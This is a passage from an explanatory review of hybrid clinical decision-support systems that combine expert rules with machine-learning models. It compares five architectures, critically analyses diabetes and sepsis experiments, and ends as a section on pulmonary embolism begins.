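# Combining expert rules with machine learning in clinical decision support: how the architectures compare

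## Five ways to combine expert rules with a learned model

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians or patients advice, alerts or risk estimates about a particular patient. A simple system might warn that a newly ordered drug interacts with one the patient already takes. A more ambitious one might use a night's readings to estimate the chance that a ward patient will need intensive care by morning.

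Developers build clinical decision support software from expert rules and learned models. An expert rule is an if-then statement that people write from medical knowledge, often using a threshold from a guideline. For example, a rule may alert the doctor if the potassium level is above a stated limit. A learned model is a program whose parameters, the numbers that determine its output, come from fitting it to the records of past patients. Learned models range from logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability, to large language models. A hybrid system contains both rules and a learned model, which developers can combine in several ways. Researchers have claimed that the choice of combination affects how many patients a system needs to learn from, how well it handles many variables from many sources, and how closely its answers follow accepted medicine.

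### Why neither part is enough

The main advantage of rules is that anyone can read them. *The Construction and Application of a Clinical Decision Support System* describes a rule-based system for cardiovascular disease. A program first cleans the patient's data and converts them to standard terms. A rule engine, which stores and applies the rules, then works through clinical decision trees and produces reminders for the clinician. Doctors can look up the rule behind a reminder they doubt, and hospitals can change rules they disagree with.

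*Neurosymbolic AI in Medicine* (Jiménez-Ruiz, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes systems built from hand-written rules as transparent and verifiable, but hard to develop and maintain, and poor at handling unstructured inputs such as free text and images. According to *Rule-Based Models for Risk Estimation and Analysis of In-hospital Mortality*, experts took a long time to develop the manual scores that hospitals use to estimate a patient's risk of dying. The rules are also never complete. Medicine has so many small but important details that a clinical expert system usually covers only one well-defined decision, according to *CDSS-RM*, a reference model for decision support software. Even within that decision, it can miss a patient whose disease is rare or takes an unusual form.

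According to *Optimal intensive care outcome prediction over time using machine learning*, a learned model in intensive care can take in large numbers of variables and find nonlinear relationships and interactions among them that no researcher specified beforehand. Such a model is complex and needs a lot of training data, which medicine often lacks. Leiser, Rank and colleagues (2023), in *Medical informed machine learning*, attribute the shortage to the continuing evolution of diseases, slow digitalisation in medical institutions, and legal conditions on the use of sensitive records.

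A model can also fit its data well and still contradict medical knowledge. For example, a hospital might treat patients immediately if they have a very high level of troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, while patients with slightly raised levels wait. If the first group survives more often, a model that predicts survival may learn to associate very high troponin with a better outcome. That association is correct for the hospital's records but dangerous as a guide to whom to treat first, and it may be hard to find in a model with thousands of parameters.

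Researchers who build hybrids mostly cite these same complaints. Leiser and colleagues reviewed 177 papers that put domain knowledge into medical machine learning and recorded each paper's motives, sometimes more than one. The most common motive, in 48 papers, was to use medical knowledge that models had not yet used. Next came limited data (47 papers), weak predictive performance (43) and a lack of trust in models (34). Another 23 papers cited a shortage of experts, which is a problem for writing rules.

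Experts supplied the knowledge in 151 of the 181 pairings of knowledge and model in these papers. Another 17 pairings used scientific laws, such as equations for blood flow, and 13 used general knowledge. In 83 of the 151 expert pairings, the knowledge belonged to one medical specialty, so only a small pool of people could have supplied it. But most of the knowledge did not take the form of if-then rules. Nearly half of the papers dealt with images, and the most common kind of knowledge concerned shape and position within them. The next most common were probabilities and knowledge graphs, which are networks of linked medical concepts.

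### One patient in five arrangements

In a 2023 scoping review, which maps a field without pooling its results, Kierner and colleagues sorted medical systems that combine expert rules with machine learning into five architectures. Ng (2024), in *Enhancing Medical Learning and Reasoning Systems*, redrew the five in "boxology", a notation that uses boxes and arrows to show a system's parts and the flow between them. Applying each architecture to the same patient shows how they differ.

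Suppose a 61-year-old woman comes to an emergency department after two hours of chest pain. The staff record her heart's electrical activity with an electrocardiogram (ECG), measure her troponin and type a short note about the pain. Her troponin is slightly above the laboratory's limit. Her ECG shows a change that one doctor would call new and another would not. The hospital has records of a few thousand similar patients, and its cardiologists have a rule, much simplified here: if troponin is above the limit and the ECG shows new changes, suspect a heart attack. All figures in this example are hypothetical.

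With *rules inside the model* (REML), the cardiologists' rule sets the structure or the starting weights of the learned model. Take one unit of a neural network with two inputs: t, which is 1 if troponin is above the limit and 0 otherwise, and c, which is 1 if the ECG shows a new change. The developer gives each input a weight of 4 and adds an offset of −6, so that the unit computes

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(4t + 4c − 6)))

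The probability p is 0.88 when both signs are present and 0.12 when only one is, so the network approximately applies the rule before any training. Training on past records then adjusts the weights. If many patients with a raised troponin and an unremarkable ECG turned out to have had heart attacks, the weight on t might rise to 5.2, and the answer for troponin alone would rise to about 0.3. The network takes in the woman's data and outputs a probability, with no separate rule to consult. This approach is appealing for small datasets because a model that starts near the right answer has less to learn. But after enough training, the weights may no longer correspond to a rule that any cardiologist would recognise.

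A developer can instead put the *rules before the model* (RBML). Expert knowledge selects or transforms the inputs, and a learned model makes the prediction. The rules keep perhaps eight of the few hundred entries in the woman's record and rewrite some of them, for example as "troponin above limit: yes" and "cardiac risk factors: two". A logistic regression weighs the eight and returns a risk of 27%. Clinicians are familiar with every input, so the result is easy to discuss, but the model cannot use a clue that the experts left out.

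Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues describe a real system that works much like this, the SimpleMind software for medical imaging. Its knowledge base holds instructions for placing a breathing tube. The software uses these to compute the area of a chest X-ray where a neural network should look for the tube. This helps when there are too few annotated images to train the network otherwise.

*Rules in training* (RMLT) affect only how the model is fitted. Fitting means searching for the parameters with the lowest loss, a number that measures how badly the model's predictions match the records. The developer adds a second term:

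total loss = mismatch with the records + λ × violation of the rule

Suppose cardiologists require that a higher troponin never lower the estimated risk. During training, the program takes a past patient's record, raises the troponin value and recomputes the risk. If the risk falls from 0.30 to 0.22, the violation is 0.08 and the training loss grows by 0.08λ, where λ is the weight given to the rule. If λ is zero, the rule has no effect, and if it is very large, the model follows the rule even where the patient records contradict it. Experts can also influence training by giving some cases more weight than others. After training, the model runs without the rule. It will probably still respect it, but nothing checks that it does so for a given patient.

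The order of work reverses when the *model comes before the rules* (MLRB). A neural network processes the woman's ECG trace and estimates the probability of a new change at 0.71. A language model extracts from the typed note that the pain spreads to her left arm. The ECG figure is above a cut-off of, say, 0.5, so it becomes a "yes". The rule engine combines it with the troponin result and concludes that the staff should suspect a heart attack. Anyone can inspect that last step, but the first is as opaque as any other neural network, and if the network misreads the ECG, correctly applied rules will produce the wrong conclusion. The cut-off also discards information, because it turns both 0.71 and 0.99 into the same "yes".

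A similar form uses the rules as a filter. *Medical-informed machine learning* (Sirocchi et al., 2024) describes systems in which the model makes the whole prediction and a knowledge-based module then checks it. If the prediction breaks a known medical constraint, the module discards it, flags it or lowers the confidence attached to it.

The last architecture runs *rules and model in parallel* (PERML). Developers have tried it on adult ADHD and acute abdominal pain. Both parts judge the woman separately. The rule engine uses a doctor's entry of "no new change" and finds no reason for suspicion. The model uses her whole record and puts her risk at 34%. A third step combines the two answers. It can raise an alarm if either part flags the patient, raise one only if both do, or average the answers in some way. It can also give no answer and refer the case to a clinician. Disagreement between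 the parts is useful because it identifies the patients about whom the system has least reason to be sure.

### Counting hits and misses

One table of counts is enough to define most of the standard measures for comparing these arrangements. Suppose a system assesses 1,000 patients with chest pain, 100 of whom are having a heart attack.

| | Heart attack | No heart attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
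| Flagged | 90 | 180 | 270 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 720 | 730 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of ill patients the system flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients it does not flag, here 720 of 900, or 80%. Positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 90 of 270, or 33%. Two in three alarms are therefore false, even though the sensitivity and specificity look respectable.

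Positive predictive value also depends on how common the disease is. In a clinic where 20 patients in 1,000 are having a heart attack, a system with the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 18 true alarms and 196 false ones, so its positive predictive value would drop to 8%.

Suppose the rules and the model run in parallel, each with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and their errors are independent. If the alarm sounds when either one flags the patient, the system catches 96% of heart attacks (0.2 × 0.2 = 4% escape both), but specificity falls to 81%. If both must flag the patient, specificity rises to 99%, but sensitivity falls to 64%. Real errors are rarely independent. The model may well also miss a patient with odd symptoms whom the rules miss, and then combining the two helps less than these figures suggest.

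Many models give a score, and the hospital chooses the cut-off. For these models, researchers usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one. The 100 ill and 900 healthy patients form 90,000 such pairs. An AUROC of 0.85 means that the ill patient has the higher score in 76,500 of them; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC measures only ranking, so a model with an excellent AUROC can still produce far too many false alarms if the hospital sets the cut-off badly.

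All these numbers depend on whose records the researchers used. External validation means testing a system on patients from a hospital or period that supplied no training data. Without it, a good score may reflect one hospital's habits, such as which patients its doctors choose to test. Many systems lack it, including most of the earlier models for predicting death in hospital surveyed in *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model*.

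### Five claims and the systems behind them

Ng derived a recommendation for each arrangement from the systems in the review. High-dimensional data, in the fourth row, have very many variables per patient, often more variables than there are patients.

| Arrangement | Recommended for | Systems behind the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Rules inside the model (REML) | Accurate prediction from small datasets | 34 |
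| Model before the rules (MLRB) | Large datasets, data from many sources | 17 |
| Rules before the model (RBML) | Explainability | 12 |
| Rules in training (RMLT) | High-dimensional data, fit to clinical knowledge | 5 |
| Rules and model in parallel (PERML) | Urgent care | 1 |

About half of the systems put the rules inside the model, and a single one stands behind the recommendation for urgent care, where clinicians have the least time to catch a mistake. Ng accordingly speaks only of promise there. (The first count is slightly uncertain. The paper's text gives 34 and its table 33. The smaller figure brings the total to 68, which is also the number of systems in Ng, ten Teije and van Harmelen (2025), in *A Boxology-Based Analysis of Design Patterns for Neuro-Symbolic Medical Decision Making Systems*, a later conference paper on the same five forms.)

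Ng took the strengths of each form from papers in which developers presented their own systems, without a common test to compare them. This is a more serious weakness than the small counts, and larger counts would not fix it. If thirty teams each built rules into a neural network, tried it on a few hundred patients and reported good accuracy, they would show that the arrangement can work on small datasets. To show that it works better there than a logistic regression on inputs chosen by a cardiologist, they would have to try both on the same patients. Teams whose networks failed may also never have published their results.

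Later work has strengthened the classification more than the advice. Ng and colleagues formalised the five forms and validated them by drawing each of the 68 systems as a refinement of one of the five. *Design patterns for neuro-symbolic medical decision support systems* (Van Harmelen, 2026) reports the same fit for some 40 systems. Five forms therefore seem to be enough to classify the field, but this does not show whether systems of one form do better than those of another at a given clinical task.

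The categories themselves are open to dispute. REML includes both fuzzy-neural systems, which reason with degrees of truth instead of yes or no, and neural networks that developers build from rules. Schmid (2026), in *Hybridization Beyond Modularity*, puts these in separate classes. In the first, the two techniques fuse into one. In the second, a developer can translate rules into a network and the network back into rules. This difference matters to a clinician who wants to read what the system has learned, and judging REML as a whole obscures it. Schmid also excludes every system made of structurally independent modules, arguing that nearly all complex AI now has that design. On this view, a parallel system is ordinary engineering and hardly a hybrid.

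How common each form appears depends on the sample. Rules come before the model in 12 of the 68 systems, but *Diagnosis support systems for rare diseases*, a scoping review, found 13 hybrids, and in 8 of them experts selected the inputs before a data-driven method processed them. Rare diseases have few patients, so if rules inside the model were the natural answer to small datasets, one might have expected that form to be the most common there. The count does not refute Ng, since developers may choose the easiest design rather than the best one, but, like the SimpleMind example, it suggests that RBML is worth trying on small datasets too.

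Kierner and colleagues found rules used in training in 5 of their 68 systems, while Leiser and colleagues found knowledge entering through the learning algorithm, roughly the same idea, in 50 of their 181 pairings. Kierner and colleagues looked for rule-based reasoning, whereas Leiser and colleagues counted knowledge of any sort, much of it about images, and left out work on clinical text. Five systems are therefore weak evidence for a claim about high-dimensional data, and researchers who want to test it have far more material to draw on.

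Ng says the model-before-rules form suits large datasets and the integration of complex data, but lists high-dimensional genomic data among the form's weaknesses. These statements are hard to reconcile, because a hospital would want to integrate genomic data with notes, images and laboratory results. Part of the conflict may lie in the word "large", which can describe both a million patients with thirty measurements each and two hundred patients with twenty thousand gene readings each. A million patients give the model plenty of examples from which to learn how to prepare facts for the rules, but two hundred give it few, and experts have few rules about most of the genes. On this reading, the form suits data with many patients and many sources, but the recommendation should not extend to data with very many variables per patient.

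The evidence is also dated, because the review by Kierner and colleagues ends in 2022, before large language models became a common component of such software. Researchers have since begun to catalogue designs that use these models, and *Design patterns for large language model based neuro-symbolic systems* (de Boer, 2025) covers the general case. Language models make the model-before-rules form in particular less work to build, because they can extract facts from a nurse's note without a training set made for that purpose. Other newer hybrids use data that hospitals do not collect. *AIM*, for example, combines long-term facts, in the form of clinically validated disease criteria, with short-term facts from lifelogs, which are running records of a person's daily life.

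If each arrangement suited a particular use, developers' choices should show some trace of it. Leiser and colleagues looked for a related pattern, a link between the motive for adding knowledge and the structure of the knowledge added, and found no clusters. Among papers that aimed to overcome limited data, 12 used spatial knowledge, 9 used knowledge graphs and 5 used human feedback. The reviewers suggest that the field may be too young for a pattern to show. They did not sort their papers by the five forms, so the result bears on Ng's claims only indirectly. A simpler explanation, also consistent with the result, is that teams use whatever knowledge they have available. In 59 of the 177 papers, the stated next step was further experiments to validate the approach. The most useful experiment for testing the five claims would fit several combinations to the same patients and score them all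 with the same measures.

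## Diabetes prediction: eight combinations tested on the same patients

Sirocchi, Bogliolo and Montagna (2024), in *Medical-informed machine learning*, ran an experiment close to the one needed to test Ng's five claims. They added medical knowledge to learned models in eight ways, all on one dataset, and compared each result with the same kind of model trained on the data alone. Together, the eight ways involve all five architectures. The task was to predict which women would be diagnosed with diabetes within five years.

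### The women and the two rules

The records come from the Pima Indians Diabetes Dataset, which a US government institute compiled from a study of a Native American community with a high rate of diabetes. They cover 768 women aged 21 or over, of whom 268 had the disease. A program that classified every woman as healthy would be right 65% of the time, so accuracies between 70% and 78% are only 5 to 13 percentage points better than that. The eight variables are the number of pregnancies, blood glucose two hours after a glucose drink, blood pressure, skin-fold thickness, insulin, body mass index (BMI), a score for family history, and age. Insulin is missing for nearly half the women and skin-fold thickness for three in ten.

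Two rules supplied the knowledge for four of the eight combinations. Kunapuli and colleagues had written them in 2010 from public health guidelines:

- if BMI is at least 30 and glucose at least 126 mg/dL, predict diabetes;
- if BMI is at most 25 and glucose at most 100 mg/dL, predict no diabetes.

The two rules cover only 35% of the women (about 269) and correctly classify 26% of all the women (about 200). They therefore misclassify about 69, a quarter of those they cover. Every woman who fit the "healthy" rule was healthy, so all the errors are healthy women whom the diabetes rule labels diabetic.

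The glucose limits probably explain part of this. Doctors diagnose diabetes at a fasting glucose of 126 mg/dL, but the researchers measured glucose two hours after a glucose drink, when the diagnostic limit is 200 and anything under 140 is normal. A woman with a BMI of 31 and a two-hour value of 130 has a normal test result, yet the rule predicts diabetes. Sirocchi, Bogliolo and Montagna chose this protocol because it was already available in logic form, and they acknowledge that it was neither the latest nor the most comprehensive.

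### Eight models and their twins

The researchers split the women into ten groups, trained each model on nine, tested it on the tenth, and rotated until every group had served as the test group. They did this ten times, with a new split each time. The table gives averages over the 100 tests, first for the data-only twin and then for the model with knowledge. An asterisk marks a difference significant at the 5% level.

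| Knowledge added | Arrangement | Learned model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert intervals replace raw numbers | Rules before the model | Decision tree | 0.712 → 0.688 | 0.579 → 0.549 | 0.664 → 0.632 |
| A network of causes fills in missing values | Rules before the model | Random forest | 0.713 → 0.720 | 0.589 → 0.598 | 0.639 → 0.641 |
| Skin-fold thickness left out | Rules before the model | Random forest | 0.762 → 0.770 | 0.656 → 0.666 | 0.680 → 0.693 |
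| An insulin-sensitivity formula replaces three inputs | Rules before the model | Decision tree | 0.721 → 0.719 | 0.579 → 0.573 | 0.642 → 0.650 |
| Extra weight on cases the rules get right | Rules in training | Neural network | 0.764 → 0.754 | 0.690 → 0.632* | 0.597 → 0.721* |
| The two rules as first splits | Rules inside the model | Decision tree | 0.713 → 0.695 | 0.581 → 0.556 | 0.668 → 0.670 |
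| Rule verdict added to model output | Rules and model in parallel | Neural network | 0.765 → 0.759 | 0.690 → 0.653* | 0.598 → 0.668* |
| Predictions that contradict the rules dropped | Model before the rules (filter) | Neural network | 0.767 → 0.779* | 0.692 → 0.692 | 0.603 → 0.647* |

The learned model changes from row to row, so reading down the columns doesn't give a fair ranking of the arrangements. A plain neural network reaches an accuracy of about 0.765 and a plain decision tree about 0.713, a larger difference than added knowledge makes in any row. The parallel system beats the tree with built-in rules mainly because it contains a better learned model.

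The four combinations that put knowledge before the model made no significant difference to any measure, but some had other benefits. A tree trained on expert intervals splits on "glucose not high" instead of "glucose at most 123.5", which a doctor can more easily relate to practice. The network of causes gave more plausible values for missing data. For three women with high BMI, a strong family history and either high glucose or many pregnancies, the usual method of filling in the median gave a low insulin level, while the network gave a medium to high one.

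The table gives some reason to doubt Sirocchi, Bogliolo and Montagna's conclusion that the intervals improved readability without loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell by 2.4 points, and with so few women per test, a real loss of that size could easily fail to reach significance. The two random forests also suggest a loss. Both twins in the second row used expert intervals and both in the third used raw numbers, and the forests on raw numbers were about five points more accurate. This comparison is rough because the rows differ slightly in other respects.

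Expert-chosen inputs would probably help more in a dataset with many variables to choose from. This one has only eight, all of which correlate with the outcome. *Human-Guided Agentic AI for Multimodal Clinical Prediction* (2026) describes a healthcare benchmark with messier data and 1,000 to 5,000 training cases, where inputs designed from clinical intuition, such as trends in vital signs, beat automated selection by a modest 1 to 3%.

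Building the rules into the tree also did not help. The researchers divided the women into three groups (diabetes rule, healthy rule, neither) and grew an ordinary tree within each group that needed one. This probably brought no gain because a tree can learn these rules from the data alone. In a data-only tree published by Sirocchi, Bogliolo and Montagna, one branch splits glucose at 123.5 and BMI at 30.95, very near the guideline's 126 and 30. In *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules* (2026), which used the same dataset, glucose and BMI were the two variables that differed most between women with low and high predicted risk. Forcing the first split on these variables adds little information and leaves fewer women for learning the later splits. Ng recommends building rules into the model when the dataset is small, as this one is with 768 women, but a tree with two rules at the top is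 a weak test of that advice.

### The weighted loss, worked by hand

The three combinations with a neural network did change the results. In the first, the rules act only during training. The network outputs a probability of diabetes, p. The ordinary loss L for one woman is −ln(p) if she has diabetes and −ln(1 − p) if she does not. The researchers multiplied this loss for some women:

loss = (α + 1) × L if the rules give the correct answer for her

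loss = L if the rules are wrong or silent

Here α is 3, so a woman whom the rules judge correctly counts four times as much as one they misjudge. For example, the diabetes rule applies to a woman with a BMI of 33 and a glucose of 140, and the network might give her a probability of diabetes of p = 0.4. If she has diabetes, the rule is right and her loss is 4 × 0.916 = 3.67. If she is healthy, the rule is wrong and her loss is 0.51. With equal weights, the losses would be 0.92 and 0.51.

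Training therefore pushes the network towards "diabetes" for any woman under the diabetes rule. Suppose that a share q of some group of such women have the disease. The output that minimises the weighted loss for the group is

p = 4q / (1 + 3q)

which reaches 0.5 when q is 0.2. An ordinary network flags such a group when more than half of its members are ill. The weighted network flags it when more than a fifth are. Its output also stops being a fair estimate of risk. If 68% of a group have diabetes, the network should ideally say 0.68, but the weighted loss is lowest at 0.89. A clinician who read that number as the woman's chance of diabetes would be badly misled.

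This accounts for the rise in recall and the fall in precision. The published averages convert into approximate numbers of women:

| System | Women with diabetes flagged (of 268) | Healthy women flagged (of 500) | Women given no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 160 | 72 | 0 |
| Weighted loss, α = 3 | 193 | 113 | 0 |
| Parallel sum | 179 | 95 | 0 |
| Filter | 160 | 72 | 42 |

The weighted loss flags 74 more women, of whom 33 have diabetes and 41 do not. If flagged women then get a cheap and more precise blood test, the 33 extra diagnoses may justify 41 unnecessary tests. They probably would not justify treating 41 women who don't have diabetes, which would happen if a flag led straight to treatment.

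In *Evaluating Machine Learning Models against Clinical Protocols for Enhanced Interpretability*, Sirocchi, Suffian and colleagues (2024) varied α from 0 to 4 on the same women with the same rules. The standard measures were best when α was between 1 and 1.5. Above 2, accuracy fell below that of the data-only network. At α = 1.5, recall was 0.689 and precision 0.657. By the same conversion, raising α from 1.5 to 3 finds eight or nine more women with diabetes and causes about 16 more false alarms. The main experiment's α of 3 was therefore a poor choice if accuracy mattered. The researchers call their weights arbitrary.

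Neither study reports an obvious control, a data-only network with its cut-off lowered to match the weighted network's recall. Lowering the cut-off, say from 0.5 to 0.35, can raise any network's recall without using rules, so the rules add something only if the weighted network has better precision at the same recall. The AUROC would normally help because it does not depend on a cut-off. But in seven of the eight comparisons the printed AUROC is identical to the balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. That happens when a program computes the AUROC from yes-or-no answers instead of probabilities. We therefore cannot tell from these figures whether the weighted loss improved the ranking of patients or only moved the cut-off.

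### Adding the verdicts

The parallel system does not change the network's training. The rules give each patient a separate score, r, which is 1 if the diabetes rule applies, 0 if the healthy rule applies and 0.5 if neither does. The system predicts diabetes if r + p is at least 1.

The network's risk estimate affects the result only when no rule applies. For the woman with a BMI of 33 and a glucose of 140, r is 1 and the sum is 1.4, so the system flags her. It would still flag her if the network's estimate were 0.02. For a woman with a BMI of 27 and a glucose of 130, no rule applies and r is 0.5, so the result depends on whether the network's estimate reaches the usual cut-off of 0.5. For a woman with a BMI of 23 and a glucose of 95, r is 0, and the system would not flag her even if p were 0.9.

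Compared with the network alone, the sum flags 42 more women, 19 with diabetes and 23 without. Recall had to rise, or at least could not fall by much, because the sum adds a flag for every woman under the diabetes rule whom the network had not flagged, and it removes flags only under the healthy rule, where the network was unlikely to raise any. The significance test on recall therefore confirms a result that follows almost entirely from the design. The experiment's contribution is to measure the false positives that come with the higher recall, which made up more than half of the additional flags.

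The threshold of 1 is adjustable, and moving it in either direction lets the network overrule one of the rules. At 1.2, the network can overrule the diabetes rule by giving a woman less than 0.2. At 0.8, it can overrule the healthy rule by giving her at least 0.8. This contradicts Sirocchi, Bogliolo and Montagna, who write that a threshold above 1 confines the network to women neither rule covers, and that a lower one lets it overrule the rules. Raising the threshold to 1.2 or lowering it to 0.8 also moves the cut-off for everyone else, to 0.7 or 0.3 respectively. A developer who wanted to loosen only the error-prone diabetes rule would need a separate threshold for it.

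### Dropping the contradictions

The filter discarded the 5.5% of predictions that contradicted the rules, which left about 42 women without a prediction. The parallel sum newly flagged 42 women. The numbers match because both systems act on the same disagreements, but the parallel sum follows the rule instead of discarding the prediction.

This explains why filtering raised accuracy and recall but left precision at 0.692. In essentially all the discarded cases, the network had predicted no diabetes and the rule had predicted diabetes. Filtering removed none of the women the network had flagged, so precision could not change. It also found no additional women with diabetes, but it raised recall from 0.603 to 0.647 by excluding 19 whom the network had missed.

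Accuracy also benefits from leaving out the unanswered cases. The network alone correctly classified roughly 589 of 768 women (0.767). The filtered system answered for 726 women and was right about 566 of them (0.779). If the hospital counts a missing answer as a failure, the filtered system's accuracy falls to 566 out of 768 (0.737), which is lower than the network's alone. About 23 of the 42 predictions that the filter discarded were correct.

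Declining to answer can still be sensible, because a hospital could refer these women to a clinician. If the clinician judges them more accurately than a coin toss would, the filter and clinician together may outperform the network. The experiment included no clinician, so it gives no estimate of that benefit. A fair report would give both the accuracy on answered cases and the share of cases left unanswered. It would also compare the filter with other ways of choosing 42 women to set aside, such as choosing those whose p is closest to 0.5.

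### Adherence to a rule and accuracy

Sirocchi, Bogliolo and Montagna count agreement with the guidelines as a benefit in itself. Among women whom the rules judged correctly, the data-only network was right 90% of the time, the weighted network 97%, and the parallel system 100%. They argue, partly on ethical grounds, that an error is unacceptable, however rare, if a known rule would have prevented it, and that a hospital might face liability for it.

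The argument has some force for a rule that is nearly always right, such as the healthy rule here, and a network that contradicted that rule would deserve suspicion. But the rule that labels the 42 disputed women diabetic cannot distinguish those who have the disease from those who don't. Following it prevents a missed diagnosis for 19 of them and mislabels the other 23. Any of those 23 could complain just as fairly that a known network would have prevented the error.

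Sirocchi, Suffian and colleagues measure this kind of agreement with *relative accuracy*, the share of the cases judged correctly by the protocol that the model also judges correctly. At α = 1.5 it rose from 0.903 to 0.965. As they note, the measure leaves out every case in which the protocol is wrong, so a model that copied all 69 of the protocol's errors could still score 1. It needs to be reported alongside the share of the protocol's errors that the model corrects. By the estimates above, the plain network corrects about 23 of the 69, or a third, and the parallel system corrects none.

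That last figure would not improve with more data. In the parallel system, r = 1 produces a flag regardless of the network's output, so even with a network trained on a million women, the system would flag the same healthy people until somebody edited the rule. The filter leaves these cases unanswered, so again the clinician does not see the network's more accurate prediction. With the weighted loss, the network can still contradict the rule if the evidence is strong enough, but the training also affects patients outside the rule. Training with α = 3 added 74 flags, and only about 42 women under the diabetes rule were unflagged beforehand, so at least 30 or so of the new flags must have gone to women to whom that rule does not apply. This happens because the network uses the same parameters for all patients, so training that raises its predictions for women under the rule also raises them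 for some others.

Sirocchi, Suffian and colleagues also tested whether the weighted network's predictions followed criteria closer to the guideline's. They fitted a small decision tree to imitate each network and express its behaviour as readable rules. They then divided BMI, glucose and the other variables into intervals at every threshold used in any of the rule sets, and wrote each rule as a string of ones and zeros, with a one for every interval the rule allows. For each woman, they compared the strings for the guideline rule and the tree rule that applied to her. The weighted network's strings matched the guideline's better at every tree size from 2 to 12 rules, even among women for whom all the systems were right.

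For trees with more than five rules, the explanations also varied less from one training run to the next. This is useful because clinicians are unlikely to trust a system whose reasons change whenever someone retrains it. However, the trees only approximate the networks. Agreement with a guideline is also only as valuable as the guideline itself, and this one seems to apply fasting limits to a two-hour test. A hospital would want clinicians to review both the learned and the written rules before treating such agreement as a merit.

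### The test with 200 patients

The claim that knowledge reduces the need for data is based on one further test. The researchers drew random subsets of 200 women and compared the parallel system with the network alone. The parallel system's performance stayed stable, while the network's dropped significantly on every measure. The researchers gave no figures for either result and did not report the test for the other seven combinations.

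The result is believable, because the rules need no training. For the 35% of women the rules cover, the parallel system gives the same answer whether the network was trained on 200 women or 20,000. But a neural network is a poor choice for 200 patients, and a logistic regression might have held up nearly as well without any rules. On the full dataset, logistic regression does no worse than the network. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) report an accuracy of 0.762 for it in *Explainable Diagnosis Prediction through Neuro-Symbolic Integration*.

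Better evidence on data efficiency comes from outside diagnosis. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) compared networks with and without added rules on several event logs, including one that records the steps in sepsis patients' care. On the small sepsis log, the rules raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 5.23% and 1.83% for two types of network. On a large log of traffic fines, they raised it by only 1.1% and 0.38%. Larger gains on the smaller log would be expected if rules substitute for missing data.

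### How far the numbers can be trusted

One entry in the published results is almost certainly a mistake. The Matthews correlation coefficient measures agreement between predictions and outcomes, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the tree trained on expert intervals, it rises from 0.393 to 0.679, far above any other model in the study, although the tree's accuracy, precision and recall all fell. The tree's other figures imply a coefficient of about 0.34. The AUROC printed directly above the entry is also 0.679, so someone probably copied the wrong cell. Ranking the eight combinations by the published coefficients would put one of the worst first.

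Some of the significant differences may also be due to chance. Eight pairs and seven measures make 56 significance tests, and two or three of these would be significant at the 5% level by chance if knowledge made no difference. This concern does not apply to the large changes in recall, which the design of the systems explains. It does not apply to the small gain from filtering either, but only because that gain follows from leaving out the disputed women.

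The dataset limits what these tests can show. It covers women from a single community, and all the tests used women from the same study, so there was no external validation. Researchers have tested algorithms on the dataset since 1988, and its collection has raised ethical concerns. Sirocchi, Bogliolo and Montagna acknowledge that two rules and eight variables are far simpler than the knowledge and records in a real hospital system.

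### Other comparisons on shared data

*Eight quick tips for biologically and medically informed machine learning* (2025) advises researchers to compare three approaches on the same dataset: knowledge alone, a model trained on data alone, and a model that uses both, but few do this carefully. Lu and colleagues used the Pima data to test networks structured as logical rules, which put the rules inside the model. An expert writes "glucose above a threshold and BMI above a threshold", and training sets the thresholds and the weight of each condition. This rule had a recall of only 0.364. A rule that joined family history, insulin and age with "and" found only 2 of 55 women with diabetes. Joining two groups of conditions with "or" worked much better, with an accuracy of 0.805 compared with 0.770 for a random forest.

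The two figures may not describe the same patients, so the apparent advantage of built-in rules is uncertain. The accuracies of the rule-shaped networks all correspond to whole numbers of women in a test set of 154 (124 correct gives 0.8052). The conventional models' accuracies correspond to whole numbers out of 768 but not out of 154, so the researchers may have scored them by cross-validation on the full dataset. Even if all the models had been tested on the same 154 women, the advantage would amount to five or six women.

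Borges-Sa, Giglio and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In *Hospital-Wide Sepsis Detection*, they tested rules, a learned model and a vote between them on 58,216 episodes of care at a Spanish hospital. The rules, known as Sepsis-2, require a suspected infection and at least two signs such as fever or a fast heartbeat.

| System | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
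|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-2 rules | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Learned model | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Both, by vote | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

The model clearly outperformed the rules, and adding the rules to the model barely improved it, with no significant difference in AUROC. If anything, the test favoured the rules, because the hospital's specialists had confirmed each case of sepsis using a modified version of the Sepsis-2 criteria on which the rules were based. Rules may add little once a model has 230 variables and some 145,000 training episodes, which fits the pattern in the event logs.

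The false-alarm figures also need care, because Borges-Sa and colleagues report sepsis in 5.4% of episodes, but their results table implies about 20%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, about 59% of the combined system's alarms would be correct if the rate were 20%, but only a quarter if it were 5.4%.

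## Pulmonary embolism: diagnostic rules built into a neural network

A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot in an artery of the lung. It can kill quickly, but its symptoms, such as breathlessness and chest pain, have many other causes. Doctors long relied on the ventilation-perfusion scan, a pair of images that show which parts of the lung receive air and which receive blood. A clot stops the blood but usually not the air, so doctors look for mismatches, areas that receive air but no blood. A large American study, the Prospective Investigation of Pulmonary Embolism Diagnosis (PIOPED), supplied criteria for rating the probability of a clot as high, intermediate or low, based on the number and size of the mismatches.

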